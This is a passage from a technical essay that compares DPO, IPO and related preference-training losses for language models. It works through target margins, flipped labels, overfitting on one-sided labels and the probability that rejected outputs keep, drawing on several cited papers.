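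DPO's margin clearly grows without bound on the scale of these runs, but whether it grows logarithmically is less certain. The predicted curve accounts for 85% of the variance in the main run. But at a margin of 1,540 nats and β = 0.1, the slope of a pair's own loss is around −10⁻⁶⁸, far too small to have raised the margin that high. Most of the rise must have come from updates on other pairs and from Adam, which enlarges its steps when gradients shrink.

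Xu and colleagues also trained DPO with more than two outputs per prompt. With 4 and 16 outputs, a logarithmic curve fitted the margins better than a straight line, but with 8 it fitted worse. Each fit had only six measurements.

### The cost of a pull that grows with distance

*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, warns that squared losses can give undue influence to outliers, such as badly mislabeled points. The warning is about ordinary regression, but it also applies to IPO, which is a regression on margins. The slope of DPO's loss can never exceed β in size, which is twice its starting value. The slope of IPO's loss has no limit, and at a margin of −50 nats it is 11 times its starting value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits IPO with giving a mislabeled pair "bounded influence", but this is true only of the margin that the pair pulls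 toward, not of how strongly it pulls.

IPO's target is relative to the reference model, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, so a margin of −50 doesn't mean that the reference model strongly favored the rejected output. If the reference model favors the rejected output by 8 nats, the IPO loss at τ = 0.1 reaches its minimum when the trained model still favors that output by 3 nats. That pair starts at h = 0 with a slope of −1, like every other pair.

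An outlier can arise only during training, when updates on other pairs push a margin far in the wrong direction. Mislabeled pairs are the most likely outliers. If similar, correctly labeled pairs have settled at +5, a mislabeled one will be near −5, where the slope is −2. At any τ, the slope is −2 when the margin is as far below zero as the target is above it. A slope of −11 requires a margin ten times the target, with the wrong sign. IPO keeps most margins small, which also limits when its own pull can become extreme. However, Xu and colleagues give only one margin per run, so a few extreme pairs could go unnoticed.

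Even moderate outliers affect the result. *ROPO* (2024) shows by counterexample that IPO is not noise-tolerant, meaning that randomly flipped labels can change which model minimizes the IPO loss.

IPO also uses training updates to lower margins on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At τ = 0.1, the loss has a slope of +1 for a pair at 10 nats, so it pushes that pair's margin down as hard as it pushes an untrained pair's margin up. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) finds that the squared loss has the same drawback in classifiers that learn to rank positive examples above negative ones, because it keeps updating on pairs that are already well separated. The squared hinge, which is Tang and colleagues' truncated quadratic, has the same growing pull on misranked pairs but no pull on well-separated ones.

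Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, make a related criticism of DPO and of SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length. In their analysis, both methods can train too hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and DPO can train too little on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. IPO pushes harder as a margin falls further below the target, but it pushes margins above the target back down. *Margin Adaptive DPO* attributes a similar imbalance to using the same target for every pair, which strengthens the training signal for pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it for pairs with a clear difference.

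Lowering a correct margin is wasted effort if the only aim is ranking accuracy, but it serves regularization by moving the model's odds on that pair back toward the reference model's.

Xu and colleagues propose TPO-H, a loss that keeps the finite target but limits how strongly each pair's margin is pulled toward it. It uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic near the target and linear further away. With target h* and a constant δ, the slope is (h − h*)/δ when the margin h is within δ of the target, and −1 or +1 beyond that. For a target of 5 and δ = 10, the slope is −0.5 at a margin of zero and −1 at every margin below −5, so the worst outlier is pulled only twice as hard as a pair with a margin of zero. As δ grows, the loss approaches IPO's, up to a constant multiplier. TPO-H also drops the reference model, so comparing it with IPO doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the pull.

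Limiting the pull also changes how the loss handles disagreement. When raters split 80% to 20% and τ = 0.1, the margin settles at 3 nats under the squared loss, as in the earlier two-output example. Under a Huber loss with δ = 2, it settles at 4.5 nats, because the minority's pull has reached its limit. The proof that single labels can stand in for win rates relies on the squared loss, so it doesn't apply to the Huber loss. A loss that is less sensitive to mislabeled pairs is also less sensitive to real disagreement, because a single label can't distinguish the two.

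## Overfitting when every label points the same way

A dataset with one label per pair records no disagreement, even if a second rater would have chosen the other output. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO overfits to such one-sided labels because its regularization strength no longer keeps the trained model near the reference model.

### Why the regularization strength drops out

Their argument needs only two outputs.

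1. Suppose that every rater prefers the first output, so p = 1.
2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p is σ of the gap between the two rewards. No finite gap gives σ = 1, so the gap must be infinite.
3. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds by e^(gap/β). With an infinite gap this factor is infinite for every finite β.
4. The second output therefore gets probability zero, however likely it was under the reference model.

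A few labels can be unanimous even when the raters as a group are not. If 80% of raters prefer the first output, three independent labels all favor it 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and ten labels do so 11% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and one time in five it favors the output most raters like less. Whenever the labels are unanimous, no finite margin minimizes DPO's loss on the pair, although at β = 0.1 a margin of 13.9 nats would match the true 80% rate.

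This overfitting is most serious for someone who chose a large β to stay close to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the margin of 13.9 nats already multiplies the odds by about a million, so an infinite margin is not very different in practice. At β = 1, the same raters' preferences would multiply the odds by only 4, but a unanimous sample turns that into certainty.

The same argument applies to RLHF, which also uses the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues think that RLHF is more robust in practice because its reward model underfits. On one-sided labels, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, but a real reward model learns a finite gap, partly because developers regularize it. Suppose the learned gap is 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of winning. The optimal margin is then 3/β, or 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 3 nats at β = 1, so β controls the margin again. DPO lacks this protection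 because it has no separate reward model.

A reward model protects against this overfitting only if its training on the same labels stops before convergence. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes fitting a reward model first and then training the language model to reproduce its rewards. It acknowledges that this requires a reliable reward model, which developers must still train on noisy preference data.

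### Three outputs in a fixed order

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a bandit problem, a choice among three outputs with no prompt. The model was a softmax over three numbers, one for each output. They trained it with the Adam optimizer for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with nine comparisons per step, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. In the main dataset, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. DPO converged to always choosing A at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when τ was large.

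IPO's solution can be worked out by hand. Write T for the target 1/(2τ), u for the margin of A over B and v for the margin of B over C. The margin of A over C is then u + v, and the loss is

(u − T)² + (v − T)² + (u + v − T)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2u + v = 2T and u + 2v = 2T, so u = v = 2T/3 and the margin of A over C is 4T/3.

| Method | Margin of A over B, and of B over C (nats) | Margin of A over C (nats) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
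|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| DPO, any β | no limit | no limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are the same margins derived earlier from win rates, and again no pair's margin equals its target. Raising A's logit would move the margin of A over B toward its target and the margin of A over C away from its target at the same rate, so the two pulls on A's logit cancel.

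At τ = 0.1, IPO chooses A 96% of the time, close to DPO's result. The experiment therefore shows that τ controls the outcome under IPO, and that a small τ still gives a nearly deterministic model. It also shows the result of each loss after very long training. It ran for 18,000 steps with only three parameters and three comparisons, whereas preference training of a language model often makes a single pass over its data.

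Azar and colleagues mention a second possible dataset, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but set it aside. Its labels are just as one-sided, but the three margins must add up to zero around the cycle, so both losses are lowest when all three are zero. DPO and IPO therefore both return the reference model.

DPO's margins go to infinity only if the outputs divide into two groups such that one group wins every recorded comparison between them. DPO can then always lower its loss by widening the margin between the groups. Unanimous labels on each pair don't guarantee such a division, but a prompt with two answers and one label always meets this condition.

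### An output that never wins

The second bandit experiment concerns an output that never wins a comparison in the dataset. Azar and colleagues consider this case less disruptive than the first, because only one probability goes wrong, but much more common. When there are many possible outputs and few comparisons, most outputs appear rarely or only once, and many of those never win. The authors want the model to stay near the reference on such outputs because there is so little evidence about their quality. They report that DPO sends the probability of an output that never wins to zero at every regularization strength, while IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls.

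The dataset printed in the conference proceedings cannot produce this result. It contains two comparisons, A beats B and B beats A, and none that involve C. The DPO and IPO losses are therefore both minimized when the margin between A and B is zero. C appears in neither loss, so its logit receives no gradient. A model that starts at the uniform reference stays there, with C at probability one third.

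A dataset that fits the description better would also include one comparison in which B beats C. A and B then remain tied, C never wins, and A and C are never compared, as the text specifies. DPO's loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero. Under IPO, the margin of B over C equals the target, which leaves C with a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. This dataset is a reconstruction, and it has three comparisons where the text mentions two. The general claim does not depend on this reconstruction, because the loss functions imply it for any output that loses all its comparisons.

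The claim does not extend to outputs that the dataset never compares, since IPO's loss leaves their probability undetermined.

### A lopsided win among four outputs

In their last example, the labels disagree. Output D beats each of the other three 75% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 75%. The authors report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favors D, which beats every other output more often than not, while DPO favors A because it gives so much weight to A's 99% win rate over B.

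If μ is uniform, the win rates are 69% for D, 50% for A, 44% for C and 38% for B, and IPO's optimal model at τ = 0.1 gives D a probability of 0.78.

DPO's reported choice of A is harder to explain. At the minimum of its loss, each output's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. With uniform sampling, DPO therefore ranks outputs by win rate, just as IPO does, and D should come first by about 8.5 nats at β = 0.1. Averaging the log-odds of each output's wins also puts D first. The stated probabilities alone don't make DPO choose A, so the result must depend on some other feature of the experiment, such as uneven sampling. If the dataset contained far more comparisons of A with B than of any other pair, DPO would put A slightly ahead of D. The example still illustrates how log-odds magnify near-certain wins.

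### Whether real preferences are one-sided

Tang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on IPO, reproduced the three-output result but doubted its practical importance. They write that preferences between real answers are almost never deterministic, and that losses such as DPO's are reasonably well behaved when preferences are not deterministic.

Azar and colleagues note that preferences of exactly 0 or 1 are common in empirical datasets. A large group of raters might still split on the same pairs, but training uses only the recorded labels. When each pair has only one label, every recorded preference is one-sided.

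Overfitting here depends on whether the model treats each pair separately. A lookup table would fit every label separately and push every margin toward infinity. A language model uses the same weights for all pairs, so a label on one pair also affects similar pairs. If 80% of a group of similar comparisons go one way and 20% the other, the group can act like a single pair with four labels one way and one the other. This averaging fails when the model can tell the pairs apart and memorize each label. Neither the bandit experiments nor Tang and colleagues' remark establishes how much a large model memorizes, but experiments with deliberately wrong labels provide some evidence.

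### What flipped labels do to the optimum

Wrong labels are common. *ROPO* cites studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40% for both human raters and language models. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 25% for the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data.

Suppose that all raters would agree, but a fraction ε of the labels, chosen at random, record the wrong winner. Xu and colleagues average the training dynamics over the flips. The margin settles where the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance, at

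DPO: h = (1/β)·log[(1 − ε)/ε]  IPO: h = (1 − 2ε)/(2τ)

Both formulas match the earlier ones for real disagreement, with p = 1 − ε, so random errors and honest minority votes have the same effect on the optimum. For DPO, any ε above zero replaces an infinite margin with a finite one. For IPO, it only changes a margin that was already finite, and Xu and colleagues show that the speed of convergence stays the same.

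They tested the DPO formula by flipping labels in their mathematics data, with β = 0.1.

| Flipped labels | DPO optimum (nats) | DPO measured margin (nats) | IPO optimum, τ = 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1,041 | 5 |
| 5% | 29.4 | 114 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 97 | 4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 64 | 3 |

The measured margins fall as predicted but are about four times the predicted size. Xu and colleagues correct for this by replacing β with β/4.4, the value they had fitted to training without noise. The formula then gives 130, 97 and 61 nats, which is close to the measurements given that they did not refit the correction. But the correction doesn't carry over to other settings. When they added label smoothing to SimPO, the variant without a reference model, the margin at ε = 0.05 was 832 nats against a predicted 29. The formula predicts the order of the margins more reliably than their size.

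If the model had memorized each pair separately, the 5% of flipped pairs would have moved the wrong way, the other 95% would have kept their large margins, and the average margin in the correct direction would have fallen by only about 10%. It fell by 89%, from 1,041 to 114 nats, which suggests that the flipped labels limited the other pairs' margins through the shared weights. This supports Tang and colleagues' view that DPO behaves better when the data contain disagreement, even if no single pair has conflicting labels.

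Xu and colleagues report that IPO training remained stable under the same noise. This only weakly supports the formula, which predicts a drop of just 2 nats even with 20% of labels flipped.

### A finite optimum is not the same as robustness

If every label is flipped with the same probability ε, IPO's average loss is (h − (1 − 2ε)/(2τ))² plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the loss on clean labels with τ replaced by τ/(1 − 2ε). With 40% of labels flipped, τ = 0.1 behaves like τ = 0.5, and the target margin drops from 5 nats to 1. *ROPO* correctly finds that flips change which model minimizes IPO's loss, but for this kind of flipping the effect is the same as stronger regularization. A developer who knows ε could undo it by lowering τ.

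Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) tested this noise level in *Provably Robust DPO*. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment classifier determined the correct labels and scored the trained model's continuations from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score after 200 steps | Score after 1,000 steps |
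|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| cDPO (DPO with label smoothing) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| rDPO (DPO with noise correction) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

IPO ranked last, but the difference between IPO and cDPO means little because individual reviews varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 for the noisy runs other than rDPO. IPO clearly showed no advantage over DPO.

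The difference in optimal margins is a likely explanation. If β and τ were both 0.1 and cDPO smoothed by the true flip rate, the optimal margin would be 4.1 nats for DPO, 1 nat for IPO and 0.8 nats for cDPO. IPO and cDPO would then have stayed closest to a model that had not yet learned to be positive. If so, IPO scored low because noise made its optimal margin too small, and a smaller τ might have helped.

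Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flips. Its loss on a pair is

[(1 − ε)·L(y_w, y_l) − ε·L(y_l, y_w)]/(1 − 2ε)

where L is DPO's loss and the second term reverses the pair. Averaged over random flips, this equals DPO's loss on clean labels. The method requires an estimate of ε, which the authors suggest tuning by cross-validation. They also prove that, if the starting model covers the relevant outputs well, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. At ε = 0.4 that is 25 times as many.

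rDPO restores the clean loss, which has no finite minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the weight on rDPO's gradient exceeds DPO's by ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never falls to zero. That was harmless in this task, where the classifier defined quality and a more positive review was always better. It would be more of a problem if raters truly disagreed, because rDPO would treat the minority as mistaken.

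The same correction behaves differently with IPO, which can correct for known random noise and still keep a finite margin. Replacing L with the squared loss moves the target on each recorded label to 1/(2τ(1 − 2ε)). At τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, that target is 25 nats, and averaging over the label flips brings the optimal margin back to 5 nats.

Flips may be equally likely on every pair, or more likely when two outputs are close in quality and raters are less certain. Im and Li study both cases. In the second, IPO's optimal margin shrinks most for the close pairs, which is arguably desirable.

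Their main result, which covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, concerns how often a trained model ranks new pairs wrongly. If preferred and rejected examples are well separated and the dataset is large, the error rate stays near zero even as ε approaches one half. With less separation, the model needs many more examples. The guarantee holds only for a limited number of training steps, and it covers only ranking, so margins can still differ widely in size.

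### Label smoothing and the soft-label reading of IPO

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, gives DPO a finite optimum on purpose. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed it in a 2023 note. It trains on each pair as if the label had a chance ε of being wrong:

(1 − ε)·L(y_w, y_l) + ε·L(y_l, y_w)

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification. For a single one-sided label, the loss is lowest at a margin of (1/β)·log[(1 − ε)/ε], the same margin that random flips produce. At β = 0.1, the margin stops at 22 nats with 10% smoothing and at 29 nats with 5% smoothing.

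*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPO fits the same description. The paper treats preference training as classification, where σ(βh) is the model's predicted probability that y_w wins. DPO compares this prediction with a hard label of 1, while IPO uses a soft label of σ(1/2), or about 0.62, and measures the error as the squared difference between the log-odds of the prediction and the label. These log-odds are βh and 1/2, so the loss is (βh − 1/2)², one of the standard forms of IPO.

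The margin depends only on the ratio of the soft label's log-odds to β, so the 62% label is not an estimate of how many raters agree. That label gives a target of 5 nats at β = 0.1. In the convention with target 1/β, the loss is (βh − 1)² and the soft label is σ(1), or about 0.73, which gives the same 5-nat target at β = 0.2.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that IPO keeps its regularization on one-sided labels only because it softens them, and that this does not require the squared loss. The arithmetic supports this conclusion. With β = 0.1 and smoothing of σ(−1/2), or about 38%, cDPO has the same 5-nat optimum on one-sided labels as IPO at τ = 0.1. When 80% of raters agree, the optimum is 2.96 nats for cDPO and 3 for IPO. When 60% agree, it is 0.98 for cDPO and 1 for IPO.

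The two losses differ mainly in how they treat extreme margins. At a margin of −50 nats, the gradient is about 5 times its initial size for this version of cDPO and 11 times for IPO. At +50 nats, the gradient acts to reduce the margin, and it is about 3 times its initial size for cDPO and 9 times for IPO. Heavy smoothing therefore produces nearly the same margins as IPO while limiting the influence of outliers, but it loses the exact link to win rates, which requires a squared loss.

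Tests of smoothing at the usual small values are discouraging. Chowdhury and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues and measured how much each method improved its win rate over the supervised starting model. The improvement was 46% for DPO, 39% for cDPO with ε = 0.1 and 51% for rDPO.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. cDPO scored about one point below DPO on average over three models, and within 0.3 points of IPO on each. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's frozen reference model already bounds the margins, so cDPO's smoothing removes useful signal. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that DPO's margins grow without bound when the reference model is frozen. A simpler possibility is that large margins did no harm on this test.

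### Early stopping

Most DPO runs avoid infinite margins because training ends. Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as extra regularization, and Asadi and colleagues note that it keeps a model from fitting hard labels completely. Im and Li's guarantee also applies to this case, since it assumes that training ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

Unlike a target margin, early stopping ends training on every pair at once, whether the pair's margin is already large or has hardly moved. The right stopping point can also be hard to find. In the film-review test with flipped labels, DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onward. IPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 throughout, so stopping DPO at step 200 would have beaten it, while stopping at step 400 would have done worse. With IPO's finite target, the stopping time hardly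 mattered, but the choice of τ then determined how much the model could learn.

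## How much probability a rejected output keeps, and whether severity matters

IPO's target also determines how much probability a rejected output keeps. DPO has no target, so one might expect it to eliminate rejected outputs, while IPO only makes them rarer. This difference could matter a lot if the rejected output is instructions for making a poison, but it hardly matters for a clumsy sentence.

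### The share that remains at the target

Setting the margin equal to 1/(2τ) and rearranging gives

π(y_l)/π(y_w) = [π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)]·exp(−1/(2τ))

At the target, the odds of the rejected output to the preferred output are the reference model's odds divided by a constant, e^(1/(2τ)). If the reference model gives the two outputs equal probability, the rejected output's share of their combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(1/(2τ))).

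| τ | Target margin (nats) | Rejected output's share | Expected number in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 378 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 269 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The last column covers only samples in which the model gives one of the two outputs. At τ = 0.1, a thousand such samples contain about seven rejected outputs, with about a 0.1% chance of containing none. At τ = 0.05, a thousand have about a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a million contain about 45.

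The residual probability is the probability that the trained model still gives the rejected output. It equals this share multiplied by the pair's combined probability, which the margin doesn't determine.

Counting samples makes most sense for short outputs such as "yes" and "no", because a model would almost never repeat a 200-token answer word for word. The formula also works for groups of answers. If training shifts every refusal to a prompt relative to every harmful reply by the same margin, the odds between the two groups change by the same factor as the odds for each pair. But training on one pair doesn't ensure that the other pairs shift by that margin.

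### When the reference model favors the rejected output

Suppose instead that the reference model makes the rejected output 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one. At τ = 0.1, the target divides those odds by 148, so the rejected output is still 6.7 times as likely after training and has 87% of the pair's probability. The loss on the pair is then zero, so the pair contributes no gradient to reduce those odds further. Reaching even odds would require a margin of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and therefore a τ of about 0.072. Reducing the rejected output's share to the 0.0067 in the table would require a margin of 11.9 nats and a τ of about 0.042.

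*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves the general rule, which depends on the reference model's bias b, defined as its log-odds in favor of the rejected output. If b is larger than 1/(2τ), a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. The ranking is right for a smaller b once the loss falls to (1/(2τ) − b)² or below. For a bias of 3 nats at τ = 0.1, the loss starts at 25 and this threshold is 4.

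DPO can correct any bias in principle, since its margin has no ceiling. The same paper shows that the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when DPO's loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βb). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.41 for the 1,000-to-1 pair, and the loss starts at 0.69. The threshold falls to 0.007 for a bias of 50 nats and to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 400 nats, a loss that no training run will reach.

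Biases of that size do occur. In one pair from the Anthropic dialogues, a user says they will check a review site for a VPN service. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, gave the rejected reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. Most of that gap is probably due to length, because each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1. DPO training increased the loss on this pair, to an average of 3.05. IPO would need a τ of about 0.001 to rank the pair correctly at zero loss, but that would set a target of 458 nats for every other pair too, leaving hardly any regularization.

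The paper also measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred output at least as much probability as the rejected one. On a dataset with several human ratings per pair, four 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO or RLHF scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The paper estimates that perfectly optimizing the same objectives would have given 93% to 99% without averaging, at the median value of β. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings were correct when validation loss was lowest.

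None of these models used IPO, but we can estimate the effect of its target. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the reference log-odds of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a set of preference pairs and found a standard deviation of 47 nats. If the log-odds followed a bell curve centered on zero, shifting every pair by 5 nats would correct only about 9% of the wrong rankings, while shifting every pair by 50 nats, the target at τ = 0.01, would correct about 72%.

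Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same data. RLHF's optimal model adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference log-odds, so it still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favors the wrong output by more than that amount. They find that this happens on 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1, and they argue that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives. But if the labels reflect the true split among raters, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whatever the reference model's bias, as shown in the derivation of DPO. The two methods differ when the labels are one-sided and DPO's margin has no finite optimum.

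The 45.5% also depends on the scale of the rewards. The average correction was 0.20 nats, which at β = 0.1 means a reward gap of 0.02. With that gap, raters under the Bradley-Terry model would choose the better answer only 50.5% of the time. When the correction is that small, the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs on which the reference model already favors the rejected output.

Their next experiment is better evidence that such bias does harm. They fine-tuned the reference model on rejected answers, taken from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, DPO's win rate after a correction for length was between 15% and 17%. Their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 24% to 28% from the same starting points. It replaces βh in DPO's loss with

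βh − γ·[1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)]

so that pairs to which the reference model gives little probability need a larger margin for the same loss. Taken literally, these reciprocals would be astronomically large for an answer of hundreds of tokens, so a practical version has to rescale them.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests a similar change to IPO, a target for each pair that depends on the reference model's bias. Suppose the final log-odds should be m in favor of the preferred output. The target margin is then m + b, and IPO's loss becomes

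(log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − m)²

Correcting every bias in full removes the reference model's influence, and with it the regularization that IPO was designed to preserve. Yang and colleagues tested a DPO version of this idea, which treats any bias toward the rejected output as zero. It scored 24% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34% for CPO.

It isn't clear that every wrong ranking needs correcting. A model that is more likely to write "You're welcome." than one particular paragraph of advice may still give good advice in other words. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising.

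### Whether DPO forbids what IPO only discourages

The argument that DPO prohibits rejected outputs rests on its optimum, which gives them zero probability when the labels are one-sided. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) prove this for a whole dataset in which no output appears in more than one pair, using a model with a separate parameter for each output. The journal version (Fisch and colleagues, 2025) adds that β can slow the approach to this optimum. With the same data and model, IPO would meet every target exactly and leave each rejected output the share given by the formula above.

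A softmax never gives an output a probability of exactly zero. In the two-output theory of Xu and colleagues, how close DPO gets to zero depends heavily on β. Reducing the rejected output's share of the probability to 0.000045 takes only 2.4 times as much training as reducing it to 0.0067 when β = 0.1, but about 145 times as much when β = 1. A developer who uses strong regularization (a large β) may therefore stop training long before DPO approaches its optimum.

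Actual runs differ just as much. If both outputs started equally likely, the DPO margins that Xu and colleagues measured would leave the rejected output with 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the pair's combined probability on the hard exam problems and less than 10⁻⁶⁵ on every other dataset. These margins are averages, so the rejected output in individual pairs could have kept much more. In the Pythia run, by contrast, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest.

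Disagreement among raters also keeps DPO's optimum from giving the rejected output zero probability. If β = 1 and the reference model gives both outputs equal probability, each output's optimal share of the pair's probability equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 5% of the labels favor a dangerous answer, whether by mistake or not, DPO's optimum gives that answer a 5% share. With the same labels, the share falls to 2 × 10⁻¹³ at β = 0.1. IPO's optimum gives the answer 39% at τ = 1 and 1.1% at τ = 0.1.

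Both losses also apply directly only to outputs in the dataset, which contains just a few of the many ways to word a dangerous answer. Whether the other wordings become less likely depends on how the model generalizes. A firm prohibition would require something else, such as a filter on the model's outputs.

With a small enough τ, IPO can make a rejected output in the training data as rare as the developer wants. At τ = 0.01, the share of probability it keeps, shown in the table, is already negligible. But τ applies to every pair, so the developer can't suppress dangerous answers this strongly without suppressing clumsy ones just as strongly.

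### One target for clumsy and dangerous answers

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of answers to a question about relieving stress from work. In the first pair, the preferred answer is hiking at the weekend (quality score 0.9) and the rejected answer is stretching exercises (0.8). In the second, the preferred answer is sharing your worries with friends or family (0.8) and the rejected answer is drinking more alcohol (0.1).

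Ordinary labels record one win in each pair and no scores, so IPO gives both pairs the same target. With τ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the rejected advice to stretch and the rejected advice to drink each end up with 0.0067 of the probability in their pair. DPO doesn't distinguish the pairs either.

Labeling each pair several times helps somewhat, because IPO's optimal margin grows with the share of raters who agree. If 60% of raters prefer hiking to stretching and all of them prefer friends to alcohol, the optimal margins at τ = 0.1 are 1 nat and 5 nats. Alcohol loses more probability than stretching because raters reject it more often.

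But raters can also be unanimous about minor flaws. If they all prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the optimal margin against the misspelled answer is also the full 5 nats. Comparing each output with many others can raise the optimal margin, but the bound on win rates limits it to 1/τ, or 10 nats. An output that always loses narrowly and one that always loses disastrously both have a win rate of zero, so IPO's optimal model lowers their probabilities by the same factor.

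DPO's log-odds have no such ceiling, so a dangerous answer that loses 99.9% of its comparisons gets a larger margin than one that loses 99%, but the margin still reflects only how often the answer loses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make the same objection to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability of a preference and not its extent. Worse answers may lose more often on average, because people disagree less about terrible answers, but this doesn't separate the answer with the spelling mistake from the one with the poison.

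### Giving each pair its own target

The most direct extension of IPO keeps the squared loss and takes each pair's target from a reward model. Fisch and colleagues call this reward-model distillation and minimize

(r(y) − r(y') − β·h(y, y'))²

The loss is zero when the margin equals the gap in reward divided by β. If the reward is 1 for the winning output and 0 for the losing one, every target is 1/β and the loss is the IPO loss with β in place of 2τ. If the rewards are instead the quality scores from Sun and colleagues' example, the two pairs have different targets.

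| Rejected answer | Score gap | IPO margin in nats, τ = 0.1 | IPO share | Distillation margin in nats, β = 0.1 | Distillation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching exercises | 0.1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Drinking more alcohol | 0.7 | 5 | 0.0067 | 7 | 0.0009 |

Distillation leaves the harmless suggestion with much more of its probability than IPO does, and the harmful one with much less. Its targets, unlike IPO's, are consistent across three or more outputs because differences between scores add up, so a sufficiently flexible model can meet them all. Fisch and colleagues prove that the result is the optimal RLHF model for the chosen reward if the reference model can produce every output and the training pairs cover them all. Once the reward model exists, the pairs don't need labels.

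The extra requirement is a reward model that measures severity. If developers train it as usual on one label per pair, it learns from the same wins and losses as IPO. It can still give two unanimous pairs different gaps, but the differences come from generalization and regularization, since no label recorded how bad an answer was. The reward scale also limits the target. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 1, so at β = 0.1 the worst possible answer gets a target of 10 nats, the same ceiling that win rates impose on IPO.

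A reward model can also be wrong about a dangerous answer. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic method that uses several reward models and maximizes the improvement over the reference model under the least favorable one. In practice, they distill from the reward model that fits best and add a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the usual order of the two models. This divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, so it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of any of those outputs approaches zero. The penalty protects good answers from a mistaken reward model, but it also makes it harder to eliminate a bad answer that the reference model gives often.

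Fisch and colleagues found that distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data, especially in its pessimistic version. Distillation requires a moderate amount of extra computation, because the reward model scores the training outputs once, before training starts, and can be smaller than the language model.

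#### An offset in DPO's loss

Amini and colleagues keep DPO's logistic loss and subtract an offset, Δ:

−log σ(βh − Δ), where Δ = α·f(score(y_w) − score(y_l))

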